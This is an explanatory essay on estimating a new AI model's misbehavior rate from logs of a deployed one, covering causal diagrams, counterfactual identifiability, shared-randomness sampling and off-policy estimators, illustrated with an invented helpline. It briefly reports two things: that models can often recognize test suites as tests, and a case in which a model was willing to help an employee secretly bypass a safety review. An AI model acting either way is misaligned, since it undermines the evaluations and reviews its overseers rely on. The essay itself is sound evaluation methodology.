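# Counterfactual evaluation of AI behavior with learned causal models of deployment

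## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Counterfactual evaluation means using records of one system in use to estimate how a different system would have done in its place. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) used it to predict how changes to the Bing search engine would affect its advertising, and AI developers now apply the same reasoning to models that converse with people. A developer has stored conversations (logs) between users and a model already in service (the logged model), but none with the model it plans to release (the candidate model). It wants to know the candidate's misbehavior rate, which is the share of the candidate's replies that a fixed measuring procedure will mark as undesired.

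Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllable User Simulation* that testing a candidate model by releasing it to a few users is very expensive and exposes real people to a model that nobody has validated. Live trials are also slow. A controlled experiment on Bing's advertising typically took a couple of months, and engineers had to build the whole modification first.

The usual substitute is a set of difficult test prompts, which is good at finding weaknesses but poor at predicting how often they will appear in use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 scored 91% for compliance with desired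 behavior on more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. The testers picked cases likely to produce failures, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the result does not mean that 9% of such conversations go wrong in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add that test suites cover too few situations and that models can often recognize them as tests.

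### Three questions under one name

Suppose a charity puts an AI assistant on its text helpline. Most people who write in are routine users, who want to know the opening hours or move an appointment. A minority are distressed, and a few may be in danger. The charity counts a reply as misbehavior if it contains harmful advice or overlooks a sign of danger. Nine in ten of the logged model's replies go to routine users and the rest go to distressed users (all figures for the helpline are invented). The model misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 replies to routine users and 200 of every 10,000 replies to distressed users, so its overall misbehavior rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29 per 10,000.

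The charity might face any of three questions, and people use "counterfactual evaluation" for all of them:

1. What happens with a new model and the same users? If the candidate is as good as the logged model with routine users but misbehaves in 300 of every 10,000 replies to distressed ones, the rate rises to 39.
2. What happens with the same model and new users? If a hospital begins to refer its patients, and distressed users come to receive three replies in ten, the logged model's rate rises to 67, although nobody has touched the model.
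3. What happens when the environment changes? The charity may give the assistant a tool for booking a counselor, rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), or forbid it to discuss medication. None of the figures above settles what the rate will be then.

The effects of the two changes cannot simply be added. The new model raises the rate by 10 and the hospital's patients raise it by 38, so adding both to the original rate gives 77. The true figure is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 300 = 97, because the new model does worst with the people who have become more common. Real releases tend to combine a new model with a change in traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists a major product change, a new tool, a world event and a seasonal shift among the reasons past traffic may not match what a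 new model encounters.

### A conversation as a causal diagram

Users react to what the assistant writes, but the arithmetic so far was based on a given mix of users. A causal diagram helps keep track of these reactions. In the diagram below, K is the kind of user (routine or distressed), U₁ is the user's first message, A₁ is the assistant's reply, and U₂ is the user's next message. Each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect.

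```
          K
        ↙   ↘
      U₁  →  U₂
        ↘   ↗
          A₁
```

K and A₁ are the only pair of variables with no arrow between them. Omitting that arrow assumes that nothing about the user reaches the assistant except what the user has typed. Pearl (2018) makes the general point in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. If the charity let the assistant read a caller's case file, the diagram would need an arrow between K and A₁.

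A structural causal model replaces the picture with equations, one for each variable:

```
K  = ε₀
U₁ = f₁(K, ε₁)
A₁ = m(U₁, ε₂)
U₂ = f₂(K, U₁, A₁, ε₃)
```

The ε terms are unobserved background factors, such as what sort of day the user has had. The assistant has one too, because a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) writes this choice as an equation of the same kind, with the random numbers in the model's sampler as the background factor. Anyone who knew all the functions and background factors could evaluate the equations in order and reproduce the conversation.

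*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) defines an intervention as replacing one or more of a causal model's equations, which produces a new causal model. In the textbook case, the intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, for example by making A₁ the number of an emergency line whatever the user wrote. Releasing the candidate replaces the function m with m*. Admitting the hospital's patients replaces the equation for K.

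Intervening on a variable is different from selecting the logged cases where it happened to have the desired value. Conversations in which the logged model gave out the emergency number probably ended worse than the rest because the users in them were worse off to begin with, so the worse endings don't show that giving the number does harm. Bottou and colleagues give the example of a medical study in which a less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive treatment to patients with small stones, who were more likely to recover with either treatment. If a hospital gave it to every patient, its success rate would be lower than 83%.

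A counterfactual, in the strict sense, concerns one particular case. Suppose a user writes that she cannot sleep, the assistant suggests a breathing exercise, and she stops writing. A counterfactual question is whether she would have kept writing if the assistant had asked whether she was safe. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard procedure for answering it. The evaluator first infers the likely background factors from what happened, including the user's silence, then replaces the equation for the assistant's reply and recomputes U₂ with the inferred factors still in place. For an intervention on the whole population, the evaluator skips the inference and draws new background factors for every user.

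Pearl arranges these ideas in a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, and holds that information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question at a higher one. For example, sales records do not show what will happen if a shop doubles its prices, because customers will react to the change. The charity can calculate the logged model's misbehavior rate from its logs, but the candidate's rate is a question about an intervention, so estimating it requires causal assumptions as well as data. Bottou and colleagues use "counterfactual evaluation" for asking how a system would have performed on average if another model had been in place when the data were collected. A randomized experiment could measure that average, so it belongs to Pearl's intervention level and the name is a little loose.

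### Which parts the developer knows

For a conversation of any length the equations become probabilities. Write uₜ for the user's message at turn t, aₜ for the model's reply, and hₜ₋₁ for everything said before turn t. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the probability of a whole conversation under a model π as a product over its turns:

P(conversation) = ∏ₜ P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁) × π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ)

The user term, P(uₜ | hₜ₋₁), is the probability that a user drawn from the population writes uₜ after the history hₜ₋₁. The model term, π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, uₜ), is the probability that the model then replies with aₜ. The model's input, which is the history plus the new message, is called the conversation prefix. For the candidate model, π* replaces π and every user term stays the same.

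The kind of user, K, has dropped out because the user term averages over the kinds, weighting each by its probability given the conversation so far. These weights do not depend on which model produced the replies, provided that the model based them only on the conversation. In that case, the model's terms multiply the probabilities of "routine" and "distressed" by the same amount, so they cancel. If the logged model had also been reading case files that the logs omit, its terms would not cancel, and user terms learned from its logs could be misleading.

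The developer knows much more about the terms for the model's replies than about the terms for users' behavior. It can run the candidate on any prefix and collect as many replies as its budget allows, without understanding how the model works internally. It can't do this with users, so it has to learn their behavior from logs. Bottou and colleagues observe a similar difference in advertising systems, where the designer knows the functions he wrote but not those that govern the user. Tools fall between the two. A calculator is fully known, but a web search or a shared code repository returns results that depend on the state of the world at that moment, so the formula for an assistant with tools needs further terms for what the tools return.

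The three questions now come down to which terms change, and changes of environment turn out to be several different problems.

| What changes | Terms that change | Where the new terms come from |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model terms | Running the candidate |
| The user population | User terms, through the mix of kinds | Knowledge of the new users |
| The system prompt | Model terms | Running the model with the new prompt |
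| A tool | Tool terms and model terms | Running or imitating the tool |
| A rule that users notice | User terms, and model terms if the model must enforce the rule | Fresh data on how users react |

For this purpose, a new system prompt is much like a new model, and the developer can try it out at will. A rule that makes users write differently is harder to evaluate, because old logs don't show how users write under it.

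Even when only the model changes, the developer usually needs the user terms. Suppose the candidate is warmer than the logged model, so distressed users stay twice as long. For every 90 replies to routine users, there are now 20 replies to distressed users instead of 10. If the candidate's rates are 10 per 10,000 for routine users and 300 per 10,000 for distressed users, its overall rate rises from 39 to about 63 per 10,000, even though the same people are writing in and the replies are no worse. Replaying real conversations is appealing because an evaluator can judge the candidate's next reply to recorded prefixes without modeling users' reactions, but the results will not include this effect.

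### The argument for forecasting

If all the terms were available, forecasting would be a matter of computation. One would draw a first message from the user terms, let the candidate answer, draw the user's next message, and carry on to the end; then one would grade the replies, repeat the whole thing many times, and take the share marked as misbehavior. The case for trusting the resulting number rests on four premises:

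1. The developer can run the candidate on any context.
2. The developer can learn from logs how users and tools respond.
3. What the developer has learned still holds under the new model or the new population.
4. The developer can measure misbehavior accurately.

Therefore the developer can forecast the misbehavior rate.

The following sections test these premises, some of which are much less secure than others. Access to the candidate is the least doubtful, at least for plain conversation. For an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network, Williams and colleagues argue that rebuilding the exact state of the outside world may be infeasible, and that running an unreleased model on live systems instead risks the harms the evaluation is meant to forecast.

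Learning how users respond to the old model and assuming that they will respond the same way to the new one require different kinds of evidence. A developer can check what it has learned by predicting held-out logs, but logs of the old model cannot show that users will respond to the new model in the same way. The theoretical reason to expect that they will is what Kaddour and colleagues call the principle of independent mechanisms: an intervention on one variable changes the mechanism that produces that variable but leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Tennenholtz and colleagues build the same idea into their formula by assuming that a user's next message depends only on the conversation history.

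That is reasonable within a single conversation but less so across many. If people tell each other that the helpline's new assistant is good with panic attacks, more people in a panic will write to it, and their first messages will differ from those in the logs even though nobody intervened on the users. Bottou and colleagues use the term "isolation assumption" for the idea that one trial does not affect the others. They concede that it is true only up to a point, and recommend tracking additional measures, such as signs of users' satisfaction, that would reveal when it is failing.

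AI behavior is hard to measure in the cases that matter most. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so an automatic grader has no undisputed standard to meet. Such cases can also be rare, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. OpenAI estimates that 5 in every 10,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages would raise about 100 false alarms for those 5. A faulty grader may still rank two models correctly if it errs equally on both, but it is less useful to a charity that needs to know the rate itself.

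Even if all four premises were true, the forecast would not be exact, because a rate estimated from a finite number of simulated replies has sampling error. For rare events, this error is much larger than any other. OpenAI does not expect its own simulations to measure behaviors that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

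## Questions about rates and questions about single conversations

A forecast rate describes a population of conversations, most of which have not happened yet. After something goes wrong, people tend to ask about a single past conversation. If a helpline user came to harm after talking to the logged model, her family may want to know whether the candidate model would have prevented it. Questions of blame often take this form, and so do some questions of fairness. Such questions belong to a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than the forecast and need stronger assumptions.

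| Level | Expression | Question at the helpline | What an answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | How often do conversations with the logged model end in harm? | Logs |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | How often would conversations end in harm if the charity released the candidate? | A randomized trial, or data plus a causal diagram |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | This conversation ended in harm with the logged model. Would it have done so with the candidate? | The equations of a structural causal model, or some knowledge of their properties |

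The expressions for the two upper levels follow Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*. In them, y is an outcome, x is a choice of model, and do(x) marks an intervention on that choice. The term yₓ means that y would have occurred if the choice had been x, while x′ and y′ are the actual choice and outcome.

The forecast misbehavior rate is P(misbehavior | do(model = candidate)), which a randomized trial could measure. No trial could directly answer the family's question, because the same user cannot have the same conversation with both models.

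A quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives it the same value. If two such models give different values, more data of the same kind does not help, since both models already fit perfectly. This differs from sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow.

### Two worlds with the same rates

Suppose the charity runs an ideal trial. It randomly assigns each conversation to the logged model (A = 0) or the candidate (A = 1) and records whether the conversation ends in harm (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Each user also has an unobserved background factor U, which takes one of two values with equal probability. Half of all conversations end in harm with either model, an unrealistically high rate chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Two different mechanisms could produce this result.

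- In the same-users world, Y = U. Users with U = 1 come to harm whichever model they get.
- In the swapped-users world, Y = U xor A, which equals 1 when exactly one of U and A is 1. Users with U = 1 come to harm with the logged model, and users with U = 0 come to harm with the candidate.

| U | A | Y in the same-users world | Y in the swapped-users world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
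| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has a probability of 1/4. In either world, the charity will see each combination of model and outcome in a quarter of its conversations and find a harm rate of 1/2 for both models. A larger trial would only measure the same numbers more precisely.

For a conversation that ended in harm with the logged model, abduction (inferring the background factors) gives U = 1 in both worlds. The next two steps, action and prediction, set A to 1 and evaluate the equations again. This gives Y = 1 in the same-users world and Y = 1 xor 1 = 0 in the swapped-users world. The chance that the candidate would also have led to harm is therefore 1 or 0, and the charity cannot determine which from the trial. If some users follow one equation and the rest follow the other, the chance can be any number in between.

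This matters even when nobody is assigning blame. Suppose 1,000 people write in. Replacing the logged model with the candidate changes nobody's outcome in the same-users world. In the swapped-users world, it prevents harm to about 500 people and harms about 500 others who would have been fine. The harm rate is the same in both worlds, but the charity's trustees might see a large moral difference.

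When the two models have different rates, the data may narrow the answer. The helpline's logged model misbehaves in 29 of every 10,000 replies. Suppose a safer candidate would misbehave in 10 of every 10,000 if it answered the same messages. If all 10 of those failures fell among the 29, the candidate would have repeated 10/29 of the logged model's failures, or about 34%. That is the maximum, and it might have repeated none of them. For a candidate that misbehaves in 39 of every 10,000 replies, the share of repeated failures could again be anything from 0 to 1.

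### Why a perfect fit is not enough

The problem in the coin example is general. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the causal hierarchy theorem. For a given structural causal model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the given model at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. According to the theorem, the structural causal models for which this happens have measure zero, which means roughly that a model picked at random has no chance of being one of them. Logs therefore almost always leave some questions about interventions open, and experiments almost always leave some counterfactual questions open.

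The theorem is about whole levels, so a particular question may still have a unique answer. For example, a candidate with a misbehavior rate of zero would not have repeated any of the logged model's failures. The theorem also applies to an evaluator who knows only the data, and added assumptions can make more questions answerable.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that if an assumption would generally let an evaluator infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones, no amount of data can verify it, though data can sometimes refute it. Suppose the charity assumes that the candidate never harms anyone whom the logged model would have spared. If a trial finds a group of users for whom the candidate's harm rate is higher than the logged model's, the assumption is false. If the candidate does better in every group, the assumption may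 still be false, because gains for some users can outweigh new harms to others in the same group.

A large neural network may not learn the right mechanism, however many conversations it is trained on. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show why in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They define a neural causal model as a structural causal model in which every function is a neural network and every background factor is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They prove that for any structural causal model whose observed variables each have a finite number of possible values, some neural causal model matches it at all three levels. They also prove that the hierarchy theorem still holds for these networks. Other networks can therefore fit the same data equally well but predict different results for interventions, and the training objective doesn't distinguish the true one from the rest.

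For example, suppose the helpline's logged model could read case files that the logs omit, and it gave an emergency number to one user in ten. Of the users who got the number, 60% stopped writing, compared with 20% of the rest. One network could fit these logs by learning that the number drives people away. A second could fit them by learning that users in danger get the number and tend to stop writing anyway. If the candidate gives everyone the number, the first network predicts that 60% of users will stop writing, and the second predicts 24% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%).

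Xia and colleagues address this by building a causal diagram into the network. Each function takes as input only the variables that the diagram shows as possible causes, and two variables can share a background factor only if the diagram allows a hidden common cause between them. In a plain text conversation, the assistant knows only what the user has typed, so the diagram rules out the network in which hidden danger determines who gets the number. If the assistant reads case files that the logs don't record, the diagram must allow both networks, and the logs can at best narrow the answer to a range.

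Diagrams are less help with counterfactuals. The two coin worlds have the same diagram, a single arrow from A to Y, so even a correct diagram cannot distinguish them, though it can exclude some other possibilities. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim (2022), in *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, describe a casino that predicts which of three slot machines a customer will choose and gives that machine average odds. Customers win 40% of the time on whichever machine they choose, and would also win 40% of the time on a machine assigned at random. Yet those who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. A diagram in which nothing influences both the choice and the payout excludes this casino, which the win rates alone cannot do. The paper also gives an algorithm that determines, from a diagram and any mixture of logged and experimental data, whether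 a counterfactual question has a unique answer.

### Assumptions that settle a single case

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, consider an evaluator who has the correct diagram, no hidden common causes and unlimited data. They give an example that this evaluator still cannot resolve. T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. The two candidate mechanisms are:

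```
Shift:  Y = U if T = 1,   Y = U − 1 if T = 0
Flip:   Y = U if T = 1,   Y = −U    if T = 0
```

Both mechanisms spread Y evenly between 0 and 1 when T = 1, and evenly between −1 and 0 when T = 0, so they fit any data equally well. But if T was 0 and Y was −0.2, they give different values for what Y would have been with T = 1. Under the shift mechanism, U must have been 0.8, so Y would have been 0.8. Under the flip mechanism, U must have been 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2.

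Both mechanisms are invertible, so an evaluator who knows the equation can work back from the outcome to the exact value of U, a step called abduction. But invertibility alone does not determine which equation is right. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that counterfactuals are identifiable under a stronger condition. The outcome must be a single continuous number that depends smoothly on a single background factor, and it must either rise with that factor for every value of T or fall with it for every value. This condition excludes the flip mechanism, in which Y rises with U when T = 1 and falls when T = 0.

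The condition means that someone whose outcome was higher than 80% of outcomes under one value of T would have had the same rank under the other. If the charity scored each user's distress at the end of a conversation, it could use this condition to calculate the score a particular user would have had with the candidate. But it holds only if both models suit the same people. If the logged model works badly for teenagers and the candidate works badly for people writing in a second language, ranks will change and the calculated scores will be wrong.

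When the outcome is either harm or no harm, the corresponding assumption is that the new model never causes a failure that the old one would have avoided. Under this assumption, the helpline's safer candidate would have repeated exactly 10 in 29 of the logged model's failures, which is the top of the range. This is a strong assumption for language models, because retraining often improves a model overall while making it worse in some situations.

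Whole conversations do not fit on a single scale, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the ambiguity returns when a mechanism has two or more background factors. Their proof starts with two independent factors that follow bell curves. Plotted together, the factors form a round cloud that looks the same after a rotation. A model that rotates the cloud for only some values of T fits the data exactly as well as the original, but it pairs each actual outcome with a different counterfactual one.

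They therefore suggest measuring how wrong a learned model might be. The evaluator trains a second model to fit the data equally well while disagreeing as much as possible with the first model's counterfactuals. On a test problem that satisfied the rank condition, the fit got worse as soon as the models began to disagree. On a problem with two background factors, the fit stayed good until the disagreement was about as large as the average difference between actual and counterfactual outcomes (both measured as squared errors). In the worst case, the learned model's counterfactuals were no better than guessing that nothing would have changed.

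### Rerunning a model with the same random numbers

Nobody can record a user's background factors, but a developer can record the assistant's, which are the random numbers in its sampler. The developer can then run the candidate on the same conversation prefix with the same numbers to see what it would have replied on that occasion. This resembles exact abduction, but the result depends on how the developer chooses to turn random numbers into tokens.

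An example with three whole replies in place of tokens shows why. The replies are an emergency number, a breathing exercise and harmful advice. The logged model gives each a probability of 1/3. The candidate model gives the emergency number a probability of 0 and the other two 1/2 each. Inverse transform sampling, a common method, lists the options in a fixed order, assigns each a segment of the line from 0 to 1 whose length equals its probability, and picks the option whose segment contains a random number.

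Suppose the logged model gave the emergency number, which is first in the list. The random number must then have been below 1/3. For the candidate, the first half of the line belongs to whichever option comes next, so the candidate would certainly have given that option, whether it is the breathing exercise or harmful advice. The candidate's misbehavior rate is one half under either ordering, but whether it would have misbehaved in this conversation depends on the order of the list.

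Gumbel-max sampling does not need an ordering. It adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = argmaxᵥ (λᵥ + Gᵥ)

Here λᵥ is the model's score for token v, and Gᵥ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of choosing each token exactly equal to the model's probability for it. In the example, the breathing exercise and the harmful advice are treated alike, so each would have had probability 1/2. Oberst and Sontag proposed Gumbel-max causal models in 2019 for sequential decision problems, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* applied the idea to language models.

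Gumbel-max models have a property called counterfactual stability. A change of prompt or model can replace the observed token with a different one in the counterfactual only if it multiplies the different token's probability by a larger factor than the observed token's. If the change leaves all the probabilities the same, the token stays the same.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that stability is a bias that suits only some purposes. If a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, each with equal probability whatever the prompt, and it picks 1, stability implies that it would certainly have picked 1 under a different prompt too. For Beckers, the probability is 1 in 1,000. He argues that if sampling is truly random, the actual reply carries no information about the reply to a different prompt, and the way to find out is to run that prompt.

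Computers generate random numbers with a deterministic program, which may take its starting value from the clock. Beckers argues that taking this literally would make the counterfactual depend on irrelevant details, such as whether someone ran the model on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. He also points out that many schemes satisfy stability and that they can give different results. In one of his examples, a new prompt gives two possible replies probabilities of 40% and 60%. Gumbel-max sampling changes these to 35% and 65%, although stability does not require any change and the observed reply does not justify one.

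Beckers's proof covers changed prompts, and he leaves changes to the model for future work. But his argument seems to apply to a changed model too, since the candidate's sampling is as random as the logged model's. If so, the question of what the candidate would have replied at a recorded prefix is again a question about a rate. The charity can run the candidate 1,000 times on the last message before the harm and report that, say, 12 of the replies overlooked the danger. For an incident review, this rate is more informative than a single reply that depends on a sampling scheme.

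The same approach does not work for the user. If she fell silent after the assistant suggested a breathing exercise, her silence is evidence about what kind of person she is and what she needed. Beckers says his result does not extend to sequential decision problems in general, which often have hidden variables. A developer could save a user simulator's random numbers and rerun it, but this would give a counterfactual about the simulator, not the user. Two simulators that predict users equally well could produce opposite counterfactuals about her, just as the two coin worlds do.

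Shared random numbers are more useful for comparing models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Benz et al. (2025) generate replies from different models with the same source of randomness. Each model still gives each reply with its usual probability, so its misbehavior rate does not change, but the estimated difference between models can become less noisy. Suppose two models each misbehave on 1% of prompts. With separate random numbers, exactly one of them misbehaves on 1.98% of prompts, and these disagreements cause the noise. If coupling makes 80% of each model's failures coincide with the other's, disagreements fall to 0.4% of prompts, and the developer needs only about a fifth as many samples. Benz et al. show in theory and in experiments that coupling can reduce the number of samples needed on benchmarks.

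They also find that coupling can change how models rank when a judge compares their replies in pairs. This can happen because a model's share of wins depends on how often its good replies are paired with its rival's bad ones. Two identical models will always tie if they share random numbers, but with separate ones each will win some comparisons by luck. A win rate therefore depends partly on the sampling scheme, unlike a misbehavior rate.

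When an agent chooses actions, the same token can mean different things in different situations. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the lion. A token-level counterfactual makes option 2 more likely in the lion scene, although the agent was cautious with the bear. The proposed remedy is to describe actions by a property that keeps its meaning across scenes, such as caution. The evaluator performs abduction on that property, predicts its value in the new scene, and works out which actions fit.

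The researchers tested this on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They altered the model's internal representations to change the person's gender, then checked whether the person's profession changed as a side effect. It changed in 40% of cases with token-level counterfactuals and in 4% with the new method. This is partly by design, because they had chosen profession as the property to carry over. Evaluators who use the method have to choose which property matters instead of choosing a sampling scheme. That choice affects only single cases. The paper includes a proof that averaging the counterfactuals over the background factors gives the ordinary interventional probabilities.

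### Prompt edits can be tested directly

Some questions that people call counterfactual need no estimate. If a developer wonders whether a model would have made the same mistake with a different prompt, it can edit the prompt, sample new replies and count. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this process and ran it mainly on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Their system, CHIVE, works in four steps:

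1. It samples 30 replies to each prompt from the model under study.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, flags unexpected behavior, and writes a yes-or-no question that can detect the behavior in a single reply.
3. An agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new replies, and measures how often the behavior occurs, using the same question every time.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

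In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". It described the function's range of outputs wrongly in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 replies was wrong. In another case, the system traced a model's willingness to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review to a line in the system prompt telling it to be direct, honest and bold.

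In Pearl's terms these experiments are interventions, since every batch uses new random numbers and the result is a pair of rates. But rates this far apart also nearly determine what would have happened in a single conversation. By the same arithmetic as for the helpline, at most 1 in 26 of Gemma's wrong replies would have stayed wrong after the renaming, setting aside sampling error.

Running an edit is also much more reliable than predicting its effect. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a certain edit would change how often a behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims). From the transcript alone, Opus rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one about 81% of the time,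 compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it tools that read Gemma's internal activations did not help. A full investigation that runs the experiments costs $1 to $2 in Opus fees.

The method is less suited to rare misbehavior. CHIVE investigates only behaviors that occur in at least 30% of replies, because rarer ones are hard to measure with small samples. If a model misbehaves in 29 of every 10,000 replies, a batch of 30 will contain no misbehavior about 92% of the time. More samples would solve this problem, but the charity still could not resample the user who would have read the new reply.

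## Estimating a new model's results from an old model's logs

We can't observe how the same user would have reacted to a different reply in the same situation, but the logs record many users' reactions to many replies. Counterfactual evaluation from such records is called off-policy evaluation, and much of the early work on it came from advertising and recommendation.

### An experiment with search ads

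Bottou and colleagues tried the method on the ads that Bing placed above its search results. An ad could appear there only if its score (roughly the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance of a click) exceeded a minimum called the reserve. The team wanted to know how clicks and revenue would change if Bing raised or lowered all its reserves. Over five weeks they recorded 22 million pages, multiplying the reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95% of pages.

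To estimate the effect of lower reserves, they gave more weight to pages with low multipliers and less to pages with high ones, so that the weighted pages had the mix of multipliers that the lower setting would have produced. To check the estimates, they ran a second, equally large group of pages during the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower. The number of ads, the clicks and the revenue on those pages closely matched the estimates. Compared with pages from the unmodified system, the randomized pages showed slightly more ads, and their clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

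An 18% cut is well inside the range the random multipliers covered. Outside that range, the margins of error grew sharply. To extend the range, the team used the fact that users see the ads on a page but not the scores behind them. If a page would have shown the same ads under many multipliers, the user's clicks are evidence about all of them. So the team weighted each page by how much more likely the new setting was than the old one to produce the page's ads, rather than its exact multiplier. The same 22 million pages then gave accurate estimates for much larger changes.

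### Weighting recorded replies

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its logs contain some randomization. Suppose every reply at the helpline is either a question about how the user is feeling (type A) or advice (type B). The logged model gives an A 90% of the time and a B 10% of the time, regardless of who the user is. The candidate model reverses these proportions. Harm follows 1% of A replies and 5% of B replies.

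Of 10,000 logged conversations with one reply each, 9,000 contain an A, and 90 of those end in harm. The other 1,000 contain a B, and 50 of those end in harm. The harm rate in the logs is therefore 1.4%.

The candidate is 1/9 as likely as the logged model to give an A reply and 9 times as likely to give a B reply. These ratios are the importance weights. After weighting, the 90 harms that followed A replies count as 10, and the 50 that followed B replies count as 450. The total is 460 in 10,000, or 4.6%, which is the candidate's true rate (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5%).

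In general, the estimate is:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ,  where wᵢ = π*(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the conversation prefix in record i, aᵢ is the logged model's reply, and yᵢ is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it did not. As before, π is the logged model and π* is the candidate. Strictly, the weight is the ratio of the whole record's probabilities under the two models, but the probability of the user's reaction is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. An evaluator can therefore compute the weights without knowing how users react, provided the logs include everything relevant that influenced the logged model's choices.

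The weighted estimate is noisy. Of the 460 weighted harms, 450 come from 50 conversations. If chance had produced 40 or 60 such conversations, the estimate would have been 3.7% or 5.5%. The effective sample size is a standard measure of this loss of precision. It is the number of records divided by the mean squared weight (when the weights average 1). In this example the mean squared weight is 0.9 × (1/9)² + 0.1 × 9² = 8.11, so the 10,000 logged conversations give about as precise an estimate as 1,230 conversations with the candidate itself.

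### Predicting outcomes, and correcting the predictions

The direct method avoids weights. The evaluator fits a model to the logs that predicts the outcome from the prefix and the reply, then averages its predictions over the replies that the candidate would give:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(xⱼ, a*ⱼ)

In this formula, a*ⱼ is the candidate's reply to prefix j and ĝ is the predicted chance of harm. The estimate is much less noisy because it has no large weights, but any error in ĝ directly affects it. Errors are most likely for replies that the logged model seldom gave, and a candidate that behaves differently will give many of those. If ĝ predicted a harm rate of 2% after B replies instead of the true 5%, the estimate for the candidate would be 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.9%, less than half the candidate's true rate.

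Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches for problems with one decision per case. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and adds a correction:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(xⱼ, a*ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ, aᵢ))

The second sum measures the prediction errors on the logged conversations, where the true outcomes are recorded, and applies importance weights to them to estimate the average error for the candidate's replies.

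The estimator needs only the weights or ĝ to be right, not both. Suppose the weights are right but ĝ wrongly predicts 2% for B replies. The direct part then gives 1.9%. On the logged B replies, the outcomes exceed the predictions by 3 percentage points on average. These replies make up a tenth of the logs and have a weight of 9, so the correction is 0.1 × 9 × 3 = 2.7 points, and the total is 4.6%. If instead ĝ is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero for each type of reply, so the correction is zero whatever the weights are, and the total is again 4.6%.

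The table adds the case where both parts are wrong. The weights are wrong because the evaluator believes that the logged model gave B replies 15% of the time, so each B reply gets a weight of 6 instead of 9.

| | Importance weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Predictions wrong | 4.6% | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Weights wrong | 3.1% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
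| Both parts wrong | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |

When both the weight and the prediction are wrong, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.9 points, which is the error in the weight (3) times the error in the prediction (3 points) times the share of the logs affected (0.1). Because the errors multiply, the bias is very small when both errors are small.

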